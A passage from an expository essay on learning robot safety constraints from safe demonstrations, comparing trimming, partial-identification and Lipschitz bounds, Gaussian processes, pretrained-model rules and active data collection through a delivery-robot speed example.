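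A newer method, from *Hierarchical Bias-Driven Stratification for Interpretable Causal Effect Estimation* (Ter-Minassian, Szlak and colleagues, 2024), builds a description of who is missing into the analysis. It repeatedly splits the sample on whichever characteristic differs most between treated and untreated people, then marks the groups that still lack overlap and gives no estimate for them. The splits that lead to a marked group provide the description.

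Some analysts may not need to narrow the population. In *Using Balancing Weights to Target the Treatment Effect on the Treated*, Ben-Michael and Keele (2022) choose weights that directly make the two groups similar, instead of calculating them from propensity scores. In their simulations, this method often recovered the effect for everyone who had the treatment when inverse-probability weighting failed. It also failed when overlap was very poor, and they recommend overlap weights for those cases.

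### A monitor that abstains

A safety monitor built on this view comes with a statement of the states and actions it covers. It may label an action acceptable inside that region, and it gives no verdict outside the region. Because safe demonstrations contain no violations, coverage alone never justifies labeling anything forbidden.

Abstaining differs from the first view's ban because it leaves the decision open. The robot might ask a person, consult another sensor or switch to a fallback that engineers have tested separately. If it has none of these and must block every action on which the monitor abstains, it will move exactly like a robot under the first view. Its log will still be more accurate, because it will show "no data" where the other robot's log shows "unsafe". An engineer can use those entries to decide what to record next.

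The statement has to use quantities that the monitor can measure while the robot is working, such as "corridors at least two metres wide, with one person nearby, at speeds from 0.4 to 1.1 metres per second", rather than "states that the operator visited often". Engineers should also fix the region before they test the monitor, for the same reason that Crump and colleagues choose their cut-off without looking at outcomes. Otherwise they could remove every state in which the monitor failed and report a perfect score for the rest. Even with a region fixed in advance, the score means little without the share of decisions on which the monitor abstained.

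Makers of automated vehicles already limit their claims in a similar way. Standard J3016 from SAE International, an engineering association, defines a vehicle's *operational design domain* as the conditions its automated driving system is designed for, such as the type of road, the weather, the time of day and the area. One system might be designed only for dry motorways in daylight. Near the edge of its domain, a system at Level 3 on the standard's scale prompts the driver to take over, while a Level 4 system must be able to bring the car to a safe stop by itself.

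An operational design domain consists of the conditions engineers designed for, which may include some their data don't cover. Suppose the domain includes both rain and darkness, but every recorded drive in the rain took place by day. Rainy nights are inside the domain but outside the data, much like the patients in the drug example who had neither characteristic and never took the new drug. A monitor would abstain on rainy nights if it relied on the recordings, but not if it relied on the declared domain.

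The domain also describes only conditions, but a constraint learner needs to cover actions as well. The demonstrations may include many passes through a dry corridor in daylight but none at 1.6 metres per second.

### Trimming the speed limit at 1.1

Of the 200 recorded passes, 195 were at speeds between 0.4 and 1.1 metres per second. Suppose the engineer limits the claim to this range, so that the monitor classifies those speeds as acceptable in corridors like the recorded ones and abstains on anything faster.

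The trim discards five real passes at speeds between 1.1 and 1.2. If every demonstration satisfied the constraint, as inverse constraint learning assumes, those speeds were acceptable where the operator used them, and discarding them loses correct information. The reason to discard them is that the assumption might be wrong. Suppose each pass in a given speed range has the same unknown chance of harming someone, independently of the others. At 95% confidence, 195 harmless passes rule out a chance above 1.5%, while five rule out only a chance above 45%. The five may also have taken place in the same wide, empty corridor, in which case they are weak evidence about narrow ones.

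The 0.1 to 0.9 rule can't justify the choice of 1.1. Crump and colleagues derived it for comparing two treatments, but speed has many possible values. If the engineer divided the range from 0.4 to 1.2 into eight equal bands, the average band would contain 12.5% of the passes, and dropping every band below 10% could remove ordinary speeds. For a monitor, the cut-off should depend on how much evidence is required to call a speed safe, which is a decision about acceptable risk.

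The robot loses a little time, since 60 metres of corridor with people in it takes 55 seconds at 1.1 metres per second instead of 50 seconds at 1.2. More seriously, the monitor can't help with the decision the robot faces. The trimmed region includes 97.5% of the operator's passes, but a robot that is running late drives differently from the operator. If its planner proposes 1.6 metres per second for every pass, the monitor will abstain every time.

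## Fourth view: give bounds that widen with distance from the data

A monitor that abstains outside the demonstrated region treats 1.3 metres per second the same as 6, although 1.3 is only slightly faster than anything the operator did. On the fourth view, the learner should instead report a range for the risk at each speed, narrow near the data and wider further away. This is *partial identification*, in which the analyst reports every answer that the data and some stated assumptions don't rule out. It gives a less precise answer to the original question, whereas trimming replaces that question with a narrower one.

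In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, the economist Charles Manski (1992) makes the general case for ranges. He argues that researchers with the same data often disagree because they make different assumptions, and that the rewards for strong findings tempt them to assume more than they can defend. He would start with what the data show without any assumptions, then see what each assumption adds. The textbook chapter *Bounds Estimation* sums up his position as preferring a range to "precisely estimated nonsense".

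### Knowing only the limits of the outcome

The simplest bounds go back to Manski's *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (1989) and assume only that the outcome lies between known limits. A relapse rate, for example, must be between 0 and 100%.

In the earlier drug example, 101 of the 246 people took the new drug, and 40 of them relapsed. If none of the other 145 would have relapsed on it, the relapse rate with everyone on the new drug would be 40 out of 246, or 16%. If all 145 would have relapsed, the rate would be 75%. By the same reasoning, the rate with everyone on the standard drug is between 15% and 57%, so the effect of the new drug is between −40 and +60 points. For a yes-or-no outcome, this range is always 100 points wide and includes zero, so it can never show whether a drug helps or harms.

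Assuming unconfoundedness narrows the range a great deal, because patients who took one drug can stand in for similar patients who took the other. Only the 15 people with no counterpart on the new drug still need worst-case bounds, which gives the earlier range of +10 to +16 points. The range is 6 points wide because those 15 people are 6% of the population.

Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, extend this to treatments that are rare but not absent. The analyst picks a cut-off c for the propensity score e. For an outcome between 0 and 1, the average effect lies between

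ψ(c) − P(e ≥ 1 − c) and ψ(c) + P(e ≤ c)

Here ψ(c) is the part that the data determine, with each missing average set to zero. The lower limit covers the case where everyone who almost always gets the new drug would have had an outcome of 1 on the standard one. The upper limit covers the case where everyone who almost never gets the new drug would have had an outcome of 1 on it. With a smaller c, the bounds assume the worst case for fewer people, but ψ(c) is harder to estimate. Susmann and colleagues compute the bounds for many cut-offs and widen them enough that the analyst may report the narrowest.

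They applied the method to the heart catheter study and estimated that, for all patients, 30-day survival was between 3 and 10 percentage points lower with the procedure (95% interval). On the same data, a standard estimator gave an interval covering every possible effect, from −100 to +100 points, because a few patients had enormous weights. Li and colleagues' comparison showed that some other estimators do better here. The bounds are useful because very few patients had extreme scores.

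Whether the bounds outperform the standard estimator depends on the sample. In simulated samples of 100 people that each contained at least one extreme weight, the bounds detected a real effect 49% of the time, compared with 3% for the standard estimator. In samples of the same size drawn without that requirement, the bounds detected it 34% of the time, compared with 51% for the standard estimator.

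These bounds are much less useful to a safety monitor, because for a single state inside the gap the range is still 0 to 100%. Narrowing that range requires assuming some connection between that state and the states in the data.

### A cap on how fast the outcome can change

Assuming that the outcome changes continuously isn't enough to bound it. Manski explains that outcomes are then close when cases are close, but that continuity doesn't specify how close, so we can't tell whether the nearest observed case is near enough to be informative. A Lipschitz constant L sets a limit: the average outcomes of cases a distance d apart differ by at most L · d.

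Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, use this assumption to predict how well a new policy would do from data collected under an old one. They split the new policy's expected outcome into two parts. One comes from cases where the old policy sometimes took the same action, and ordinary methods can estimate it. The other comes from cases where the old policy never did. For each case x in the second part, the average outcome μ(x) must lie between

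lower(x) = maxⱼ [ μ(xⱼ) − L · d(x, xⱼ) ]

upper(x) = minⱼ [ μ(xⱼ) + L · d(x, xⱼ) ]

where j runs over the observed cases. If the outcome is a probability, the analyst also cuts the range off at 0 and 1. Averaging these limits over the unseen cases, and adding the estimated part, gives the range for the policy. With L set to infinity, only the cut-off at 0 and 1 remains, which brings back Manski's bounds.

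The nearest observation often sets the limit, but not always. Suppose L is 0.1, and an unseen case has a neighbour at distance 1 with a risk of 0.10 and another, on the other side, at distance 1.5 with a risk of 0.02. The nearer neighbour caps the risk at 0.20, but the further one sets the limit because it caps the risk at 0.17.

It may seem surprising that such a simple formula is enough. The Lipschitz condition also applies between pairs of unseen cases, so giving one of them a low value might force another to be higher. The analyst would then have to solve for all the values together, as a linear program with a constraint for every pair. Khan and colleagues show that the constraints between unseen cases never matter. Let A be an observed case, and let B and C be unseen. The lowest possible value at B is μ(A) − L · d(A, B). Going on from B to C gives a floor of

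μ(A) − L · [ d(A, B) + d(B, C) ]

But the direct floor at C, μ(A) − L · d(A, C), is at least as high as the floor through B, because going through B can't be shorter than going directly from A to C. Each unseen case can therefore take its own lowest value without affecting the others. The computation grows with the square of the number of cases, whereas a general solver could need up to the fifth power.

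These bounds are also the tightest possible under the Lipschitz assumption alone, even with unlimited data from the old policy. A Gaussian process would indicate which values within the bounds are more likely, but it needs stronger assumptions.

### Two tests where the answer was available

Khan and colleagues tested the bounds on real datasets in which they had created the gaps themselves, so that they could check the results. The first contained 1,299 yeast records, each with eight measurements and one of four class labels. An action was a guess at the class, and the outcome was 1 if the guess was right. The old policy never guessed a class to which a fitted model gave a probability below 5%, while the new policy sometimes did. This is how often the interval contained the new policy's true value, to within 0.01:

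| Cap L | 1,000 records sampled | 10,000 records sampled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0% |
| 2 | 60% | 10% |
| 3 | 65% | 97% |
| 5 | 71% | 98% |
| None (Manski) | 75% | 99% |

The low caps failed because the fitted outcomes for the observed cases already varied faster than the caps allowed. No function then satisfies the assumption, so the method gives no interval, which counts as a miss. Even Manski's bounds contained the truth only 75% of the time with 1,000 records, although their assumption was certainly true. The intervals don't account for sampling error, a problem Khan and colleagues leave to future work.

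They then compared interval widths with those of an earlier method that does build in a margin for estimation error, using measurements converted to yes-or-no values and L set to 1. With 1,000 records, the average widths were 0.0031 for the new method and 0.0049 for the earlier one; with 3,000, they were 0.0017 and 0.0024. Across all sample sizes, the earlier method's intervals were 43% to 58% wider.

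The second test used visits to Yahoo's front page in May 2009, when the site chose its featured article at random. Khan and colleagues kept only the visits that were consistent with a more selective policy, under which users who scored 0.5 or less on one characteristic saw only articles likely to do well. They then asked how many clicks the site would get if it lowered that threshold and showed all the articles to more people.

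| New threshold | Share of cases without overlap | Reduction in width compared with Manski's bounds, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 4.3% | 91.5% |
| 0.35 | 7.0% | 83.7% |
| 0.30 | 10.8% | 79.1% |
| 0.25 | 16.8% | 73.5% |

As the threshold fell, the gap contained more users, and some of them were further from anyone who had seen the withheld articles. A model that extrapolated overestimated the clicks, and its error grew with the gap. The bounds also widened, as they should. With the larger values of L, they consistently overlapped the confidence interval from the full randomised data.

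### How fast the late robot may go

Khan and colleagues assume that similar users respond similarly to the same article, but they assume nothing about similar articles. The delivery robot example needs an assumption that links one action to another, because we want to know what a pass at 1.2 metres per second shows about a pass at 1.6.

In *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*, Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026) provide this link for continuous treatments. They apply the Lipschitz cap to treatment and characteristics together. For each unsupported combination, they anchor the range at the nearest point in a region with adequate data and let it widen with distance from that point. Using one anchor doesn't always give the narrowest range, but it makes confidence intervals easier to construct. They use the method to study pesticide exposure and high blood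 pressure among women in California's Salinas Valley. Exposures to five of the seven pesticide classes were strongly correlated, so a policy that reduced only some of them would create combinations that hardly anyone had experienced. For one poorly supported change, the bounds led to a different conclusion about the risk of high blood pressure than an analysis that assumed positivity.

For the robot, suppose a separate trial has established that 2% of passes at 1.2 metres per second harm someone, perhaps by knocking a bag or making a person stumble. The building manager will accept a risk of up to 5%. (Both figures are far too high for a real corridor, but they keep the arithmetic simple.) At a speed v above 1.2, the risk lies between

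0.02 − L · (v − 1.2) and 0.02 + L · (v − 1.2)

with a floor of zero.

| Speed (m/s) | Risk if L = 0.1 per m/s | Risk if L = 0.3 per m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1.3 | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0 to 0.05 |
| 1.4 | 0 to 0.04 | 0 to 0.08 |
| 1.5 | 0 to 0.05 | 0 to 0.11 |
| 1.6 | 0 to 0.06 | 0 to 0.14 |

If L is 0.1, the monitor can clear speeds up to 1.5, and if L is 0.3, only up to 1.3. In both cases it can't clear 1.6, because the top of the range is above 5%, and it can't classify 1.6 as unsafe, because the range includes zero. The robot can therefore go faster than the first and third views would allow, but how much faster depends entirely on L.

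An engineer might add the assumption that going faster never makes a pass safer. This assumption raises the bottom of every range to 0.02 but leaves the top unchanged, so it doesn't help the robot go faster.

### How steep the risk would have to be

Since nobody knows L, Ma and colleagues vary it to find the value at which a conclusion fails. The pass at 1.6 stays within the 5% ceiling as long as L is at most 0.03/0.4 = 0.075 per metre per second. The engineer then has to judge whether the risk could rise faster than that, which is easier to discuss than L in the abstract. Khan and colleagues recommend the same procedure. In the Yahoo data, lowering the threshold to 0.30 was guaranteed to keep the click rate at 4.5% or more if L was at most 0.5.

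To help with the judgement, Ma and colleagues measure how steeply the outcome changes where there are data. They fit a model to the retained cases, calculate the slope between pairs of them, and take a high percentile, such as the 95th, because noise can make the steepest slopes misleading. Suppose the trial also found a risk of 1.2% at 1.0 metre per second. The risk then rose by 4 percentage points per metre per second between 1.0 and 1.2, so it would have to rise nearly twice as steeply beyond 1.2 to exceed the ceiling at 1.6.

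For an average effect, their method uses ordinary statistics for the people with good overlap and a worst-case calculation for the rest. The worst-case calculation covers every outcome function that satisfies the cap and, unlike the intervals of Khan and colleagues, allows for sampling noise. Adding the two intervals gives one for the whole population. In their simulation, the 80th percentile of the slopes gave an L of about 5 and the 95th gave about 14. The lower L could understate the uncertainty about the people with poor overlap, while the higher L produced intervals that reliably contained the true effect.

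With the Pennsylvania data on unemployed people, the 95th percentile gave an L of 0.32. The resulting range contained the true effect for the excluded people in all 100 runs, at every degree of overlap tested. The combined interval also remained valid when the trimmed interval failed.

The worst-case range can also show where new data would help most. In another simulation, Ma and colleagues compared sampling a gap in the middle of the range with sampling gaps at the two ends. Propensity scores hardly distinguished the two plans, but the bounds strongly favoured the ends because known cases on both sides already constrained the middle. Ordinary trimmed intervals contained the true effect 90% of the time after sampling the ends and 5% of the time after sampling the middle.

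### A proof for the space between recorded states

Robotics researchers use the same inequality to prove things about safety monitors. Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, train a barrier function B for a system whose equations of motion they know. As before, B should be positive at safe states, and some available action must satisfy

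(rate of change of B) + α(B) ≥ 0

A computer can check this condition at each recorded state, using the action the demonstrator took there. But the robot will pass through states between the recorded ones, so Robey and colleagues demand more than they need at the recorded states. Let q(x) be the left-hand side for a fixed action. They require q to be at least a margin γ at every recorded state xᵢ, and they require every state in the covered region to be within a distance ε of a recorded one. If q can't change faster than L per unit of distance, then

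q(x) ≥ q(xᵢ) − L · ‖x − xᵢ‖ ≥ γ − L · ε

This is never negative as long as ε ≤ γ/L. A steeper function therefore needs either more closely spaced demonstrations or a larger margin. Similar conditions ensure that B itself has the right sign between samples. In a two-dimensional test, every point in the region was within 0.0167 of a recorded state and the margin for B was 0.1, so B had to change by at most 6 per unit of distance. Robey and colleagues computed B's slopes and confirmed that it met this condition and the others.

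They could do this because L describes a function they had trained and equations they already knew. In the speed example, L describes how dangerous corridors are, and no amount of computing will reveal it. (Even for a trained function, the calculation can be hard. Finding the exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is computationally intractable in general, so engineers use upper bounds.)

The proof applies between recorded states but not beyond the region they cover. Robey and colleagues assume that every state within ε of a recorded one is safe. They surround the covered region with a ring of artificial samples and train B to be negative on those samples, whether or not the states are dangerous. In the two-dimensional test, runs that began well outside the covered region still moved into the safe set, an encouraging result that the theorem doesn't guarantee.

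Covering a region also takes many more samples when the state has more dimensions. At ten samples per dimension, a two-dimensional region needs 100 and a six-dimensional one needs a million. The paper's other experiment had a six-dimensional state, made up of the positions and headings of two aircraft. Robey and colleagues learned one barrier function from an automatic controller and another from people steering the aircraft in a browser game. Both functions kept the aircraft apart in simulation for every starting position tested. Demonstrations helped here by concentrating the samples in the part of the state space where sensible flying takes place.

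### Choosing the cap and the distance

The data can show that a cap is too low, but not that it is high enough. If the outcomes of two observed cases differ by more than L · d, then L is too low. If no pair does, the outcome may still be steeper where there are no data. Khan and colleagues acknowledge this, and Manski describes the failure of a model outside the data as "inherently not detectable". The check inside the data also depends on the sample size. In the yeast test, a cap of 2 was compatible with the fitted outcomes in 99.5% of samples of 5,000 records, but in only 10.6% of samples of 10,000.

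The percentile method of Ma and colleagues relies on the outcome being about as smooth in the gap as elsewhere. This may be reasonable when doctors withhold a drug for administrative reasons, but it is less so for a careful operator, who may have stopped at 1.2 because the risk starts to climb there. In that case, the slopes below 1.2 would underestimate the slopes above it.

Defenders of bounds can answer that every method of extrapolation makes such an assumption, and that a stated L gives people something definite to dispute. An engineer who clears the pass at 1.6 must assume a slope of at most 0.075, and a colleague can object to that number. An engineer who uses a regression line assumes more, since the line gives one exact value at 1.6, but the assumption is harder to see. Stating L shows the two engineers what they disagree about, but I don't think it solves the problem, because they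 may need new data to settle the dispute.

The ranges also depend on how the engineer measures distance. Suppose that in a recorded pass, the robot moves at 1.2 metres per second and leaves a gap of 1 metre to the person. One new pass is at 1.6 metres per second with the same gap, and another is at the original speed with a gap of 0.6 metres. In metres and seconds, both are 0.4 away from the recorded pass, so both get the same range. If the engineer records the gap in centimetres, the second pass is 40 away, and its range becomes a hundred times wider before any cut-off. The engineer can set a separate cap for each quantity, but then has to justify several numbers.

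Adding quantities makes the ranges wider because it puts cases farther apart. If each quantity runs from 0 to 1 and cases are spread evenly, two random cases are about 0.33 apart on average with one quantity and about 3.2 apart with 60. Khan and colleagues also mention a separate problem with categories. The average outcome may differ greatly from one category to the next, so only a large L is believable. A wet floor is one step from a dry floor on any list of floor conditions, but the robot may take twice as long to stop on it.

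### Cliff edges and margins

The risk of harm can also rise sharply. Suppose it stays at 2% up to 1.4 metres per second and then climbs to 90% by 1.5. To allow for this, the cap on how fast risk rises with speed has to be at least 8.8 per metre per second. Starting from 1.2, the monitor could then clear only another 0.003 metres per second before the upper bound on risk reached 5%. A lower cap would let it clear more, but would understate how fast risk can rise, so the monitor might clear dangerous speeds.

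One reply is to bound a quantity that changes gradually even when harm does not. Suppose a person may step out 1 metre in front of the robot, which brakes at 1 metre per second squared. Ignoring reaction time, it needs v²/2 metres to stop, so the distance left over is

m(v) = 1 − v²/2

A yes-or-no collision label flips at 1.41 metres per second, so no finite L can bound its rate of change, but the margin m passes smoothly through zero at that speed. The margin is 0.28 metres at 1.2 metres per second, and between 1.2 and 1.6 metres per second it shrinks by at most 1.6 metres for each extra metre per second. The monitor can therefore clear speeds up to 1.2 + 0.28/1.6, or about 1.37 metres per second, which is close to the true limit of 1.41. With a more cautious L of 3, it would clear speeds up to 1.29 metres per second.

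Robey and colleagues used a margin of this kind in the aircraft experiment, where safety meant keeping a minimum separation. Engineers still have to choose L when they use a margin, but they can often work out how quickly a distance or a braking time changes, which they can't do for a label. In the corridor, the cap of 1.6 came from knowing how the robot brakes, not from watching it.

### When no recording contains any harm

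The speed example began with a measured risk of 2%, which ordinary demonstrations don't provide. A model fitted to the operator's 200 harmless passes has a slope of zero everywhere, so the percentile method would give an L of zero, and the estimated risk would then be zero at any speed.

Using L = 0.1 from elsewhere doesn't fix this. With a risk of zero at 1.2, the monitor would clear speeds up to 1.7, faster than the 1.5 it cleared when the trial had found some harm, even though it now has less information. The mistake is to treat no recorded harm as a measured risk of zero. The five passes above 1.1 are consistent with a risk of up to 45%, so the range already extends far above the ceiling before the robot goes any faster. To show with 95% confidence that the risk at 1.2 is at most 2%, the operator would need 149 harmless passes at that speed.

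Margins give the learner more information, because they vary between harmless passes. The recordings may show that the robot came within 80 centimetres of one person and 40 of another, and the learner can bound how that distance would change at higher speeds. But the engineer must already know that distance is what matters and how much is enough. If the operator slowed down because the noise startled patients, a bound on distance would allow passes that the operator would never have made.

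## Fifth view: fill the gap with outside knowledge or new data

If the best estimate of the risk at 1.6 metres per second is between 0 and 14%, the robot will face the same uncertainty every time it is late. On the fifth view, engineers should fill such a gap instead of describing it. They often know things that the recordings don't contain, such as how the robot brakes or what a wet-floor sign means. They can also collect data that the operator never had a reason to produce. They do this work once, whereas a robot that abstains or slows down because of the gap must do so on every trip.

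### Extending a trend beyond the data

Researchers who advise regulators often can't drop the cases that lack good comparisons, because a regulation will apply to everybody. In *Estimating Population Average Causal Effects in the Presence of Non-Overlap*, Nethery, Mealli and Dominici (2018) studied whether compressor stations, which pump natural gas along pipelines, raise cancer deaths in the surrounding counties. Their data covered 978 counties in the middle of the United States, 291 of which had a station. About 12% of the counties had propensity scores so extreme that there were few similar counties to compare them with.

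Their method uses one model where overlap is good and another where it is poor.

1. Among the counties with good overlap, a sum of many small decision trees predicts what each county's death rate would have been with the opposite exposure. This gives an estimated effect for each county.
2. A smooth curve through these effects extends their trend to the remaining counties. The trees would do this badly, because their predictions go flat beyond the data.
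3. Each extrapolated effect gets an extra variance of 10 · d · R. Here d is the distance from the county's propensity score to the nearest one with good overlap, and R is the range of the effects from step 1.

If the effects in step 1 span 4 units, a county 0.1 outside the overlap region gets an extra variance of 4, or a standard deviation of 2.

Across all counties, a station added an estimated 0.99 to the change in thyroid cancer mortality between 1980 and 2014 (95% interval −0.31 to 2.24). After trimming, the estimate was 1.09 (95% interval 0.13 to 2.04). Only the trimmed interval excludes zero, and it applies to a somewhat more urban set of counties. Under another reasonable definition of overlap, the trimmed effect was no longer statistically significant, while the estimate for all counties hardly changed.

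Zhu and colleagues avoid drawing a line between the two regions by using a *Gaussian process*. This model treats the unknown effect as a random curve whose values are strongly correlated at nearby points and almost unrelated at distant ones. Take one patient at x₁ who had the treatment and another at x₂ who did not. If we already know how patients do without treatment, the variance of the estimated effect for the second patient is

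η² [ 1 − η²/(σ² + η²) · exp(−((x₁ − x₂)/l)²) ]

where η is the standard deviation of the effect before seeing any data, σ is the noise in the outcomes, and l is the length scale, which sets how quickly the correlation fades. With η = 1 and σ = 0.5, the standard deviation grows like this:

| Distance from the treated patient | Standard deviation of the effect |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 |
| Half of l | 0.61 |
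| l | 0.84 |
| Twice l | 0.99 |

It never exceeds 1. Lipschitz bounds keep widening until they reach the limits of the outcome, but a Gaussian process's uncertainty levels off at the analyst's starting assumptions. Its estimate also returns to those assumptions, which for Zhu and colleagues means an effect of zero. An engineer who built a safety monitor this way would have to choose what it assumes far from the data, and choosing "forbidden" would bring back the first view there, while "permitted" would bring back the second.

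How fast the uncertainty should grow is also partly a choice. Zhu and colleagues applied both methods to 617 women from the heart catheter study to estimate the procedure's effect on deaths within 180 days. The Gaussian process gave a range of about −3 to +10 percentage points, while the method of Nethery and colleagues gave −11 to +18.

### When the model has the wrong shape

A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. Zhu and colleagues simulated curved effects and fitted an ordinary linear model to them. The linear model's intervals contained the true effect 94% of the time when the gap in overlap was small, 55% when it was medium, and 14% when it was large. The Gaussian process's intervals contained it more than 99% of the time in all three cases.

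It did much worse with many variables. Its intervals contained the truth 43% of the time when the data had 10 relevant variables, and only 7% when the researchers added 25 irrelevant ones. The two-stage method's intervals contained the truth about half the time in these tests, although Nethery and colleagues had reported over 95% for scenarios with the same description. In their own simulations where the propensity model had the wrong form, the figure was 62%, 55% and 35% as the gap grew. A robot's state can easily have dozens of variables, so an engineer shouldn't assume that such error bars are accurate.

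Both methods are meant for random gaps. If a group is missing from the sample by chance, there is some reason to expect its outcomes to follow the trend among similar people. That reason doesn't apply to actions that are missing because they are forbidden, so a curve fitted to speeds below 1.2 metres per second has the same weakness as a Lipschitz constant estimated from the same speeds.

### Rules from a pretrained model

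Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, have learned a great deal about hazards from internet data. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder et al., 2026) uses one to write a robot's safety rules while the robot drives, without any demonstrations. The model lists safe and unsafe regions in the camera image, such as "on the floor" and "around the wet-floor sign". Other software locates these regions in the image and marks them on a map, and a control barrier function keeps the robot out of the unsafe ones.

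| System | Dangerous tasks handled safely | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model, simulation | 28 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Language model writing rules in advance, simulation | 5 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Obstacle avoidance only, simulation | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Vision-language model, real robot | 13 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

The gain over obstacle avoidance is large, but the 30 dangerous runs were only six tasks, each repeated five times. In a separate test on 100 images, the model got 91% of the safe regions and 85% of the unsafe ones right. It was a fairly small model from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. It also took about four seconds per image, and a robot moving at 1.2 metres per second travels nearly five metres in that time. In the simulated failures caused by wrong rules, the model identified the hazard, but too late.

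These rules describe places, so they can't express a speed limit. Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, learn something closer to one, namely how near one object may safely come to another. They had seven short videos of a person carrying objects around other objects, and a language model's safety ratings for about 60,000 pairs of objects. Bayes' rule combines the two:

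P(safe | closer than d) = P(closer than d | safe) · P(safe) / P(closer than d)

Each term refers to a particular pair of objects. The videos supply the first term on the right, and the language model supplies P(safe). The denominator is still unknown because it includes unsafe handling, which nobody recorded. Chen and colleagues therefore assume it is the same for every pair and leave it out. The result can rank a laptop near a cup of water as riskier than a book near the same cup, but it can't show whether either risk is above 5%.

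In two scenes, this model chose the same safest and riskiest videos as a panel of 17 people. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 on their own agreed with the panel between 31% and 75% of the time, depending on the version. The combined model made only four choices, though, and the chatbots saw fewer frames of each video. Still, the result suggests that a few demonstrations can correct a pretrained model's judgement. However, they correct it mainly for objects like those in the videos, and the engineer wanted the pretrained model for everything else.

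Pretrained knowledge also has gaps. *HazardArena* (2026) tested robot-control models on matched pairs of safe and dangerous scenes. Further training on safe examples alone made the models better at the safe tasks but also more likely to carry out the dangerous ones. Adding a vision-language model as a safety check introduced that model's blind spots. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) treats any fixed list of constraints as incomplete and adds new ones as the robot encounters new hazards, which helps the next robot more than the one that met the hazard.

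### Letting the learner choose where to look

New data are most useful where the learner has the least information. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) presents an algorithm based on this idea.

1. The learner counts its visits N to each state-action pair and records where the action led. In every state it visits, it also records what the demonstrator would do there.
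2. For each pair, it calculates how wrong its estimated cost could be. This is the smaller of σ√(ℓ/2N) and the highest possible cost, where ℓ grows only logarithmically with N.
3. It plans a trip as if that possible error were the reward, which takes it towards the pairs it knows least about.
4. It updates its estimates and repeats until the largest possible error is small enough.

Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed is at most

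σ² · S · A / ((1 − γ)² ε²)

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and ε is the acceptable error in expected total cost. Halving ε takes four times as many samples. The constant σ grows roughly as 1/(1 − γ)², so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by about a million if nothing else changes. σ also grows when some action is only slightly better or worse than the demonstrator's, because the learner then needs precise estimates to tell which.

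A later paper by Yue and colleagues gives a bound for a learner that can sample any state-action pair on demand, as in a simulator. This bound depends on S, A, ε and γ in nearly the same way as the bound for a learner that must travel to each state, so having to travel doesn't make the guarantee much worse.

The harder requirement is a demonstrator who can say what to do in every state the learner reaches. If the robot drives into the basement, the operator has to be available to take over. This adds demonstrations in the missing states, but still no examples of forbidden actions, since a careful operator avoids those in the basement too. The learner still has to infer the constraint from rewards the operator gave up, as in the second view. In two of the four grid worlds that Yue and colleagues tested, the learner never recovered the whole constraint, because parts of it had no effect on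 the best behaviour. The method also leaves out states where every action breaks the constraint, since the demonstrator has no acceptable action to show.

The exploration itself may also be unsafe. A second version of the algorithm saves samples by trying only policies that might be the best, and it learned fastest in the experiments. But it relies on the current estimate of those policies' cost, which can be badly wrong early on.

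### A label, a demonstration or a test

In 2011, Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published DAgger, a method that calls the expert back to correct the learner. Later methods learn from people who step in when the machine is about to do something wrong. Liu and colleagues point out that these methods work even where a person couldn't operate the system well enough to demonstrate the task.

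Neither approach involves asking the operator directly whether a particular action is allowed. An operator who says "I'd do 1.1 here" hasn't said whether 1.6 is allowed. If there is a single speed limit between 1.2 and 2.0 metres per second, four yes-or-no answers can locate it to within 0.05 by halving the range each time. Asking also puts nobody in danger, because the robot doesn't have to enter the state.

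But the answers have to be right, and if each has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, all four will be right only 66% of the time. People may be especially unreliable about states they have never encountered. An operator who has watched the robot stop in 72 centimetres from 1.2 metres per second might expect it to need a third more distance, or 96 centimetres, from 1.6 metres per second. It actually needs 128 centimetres, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed.

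The learner can request a demonstration from a chosen start instead of a label. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* fits a Gaussian process to the constraint and samples several plausible constraints from it. The method finds the point on the edge of each sample where the model is least certain, then picks a start and a goal so that the demonstrator's best route should touch the real edge near that point. In simulation and on a seven-jointed robot arm, this located constraints more accurately than using random starts and goals. The demonstrator doesn't have to violate the constraint, but their route must be close to the best among similar routes.

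A physical test measures what happens, so it can catch the operator's mistake about stopping distance. It is also the only one of these methods that may cause the harm it is meant to detect. Engineers should not drive a robot at patients to find out whether 1.6 is too fast, but they can use a dummy or a simulator. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes 5,000 simulated runs of robots handling objects, 88.6% of which include a violation, which safe demonstrations lack. But a simulator is also outside knowledge, and it may be wrong about states where nobody has compared it with a real robot.

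### Which gaps each remedy can close

| Remedy | Missing by chance | Safe, but the demonstrator had no reason to go | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating from nearby data | Often, if the trend continues | Only if it resembles visited states | Not reliably |
| Rules from a pretrained model | Only for familiar kinds of hazard | Only for familiar kinds of hazard | Only for familiar kinds of hazard |
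| Asking for a label | If the person knows | If the person knows | If the person knows |
| Demonstration from a chosen start | Yes | Yes | Indirectly, near the edge |
| Physical test | Yes | Yes | With a harmless stand-in |

The case for the fifth view is strongest when labels are easy to get or a stand-in behaves much like what it replaces. Otherwise, an engineer who tries to close the gap mostly replaces an admitted unknown with an assumption, and reporting the fourth view's bounds would be more honest.

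### Trying 1.6 on a dummy

The engineer starts by asking why no recorded pass was faster than 1.2 metres per second. Suppose it was because the motor had a cap, which someone has since removed. The gap was structural, but its cause had nothing to do with danger, so it is not evidence that 1.6 metres per second is either safe or unsafe.

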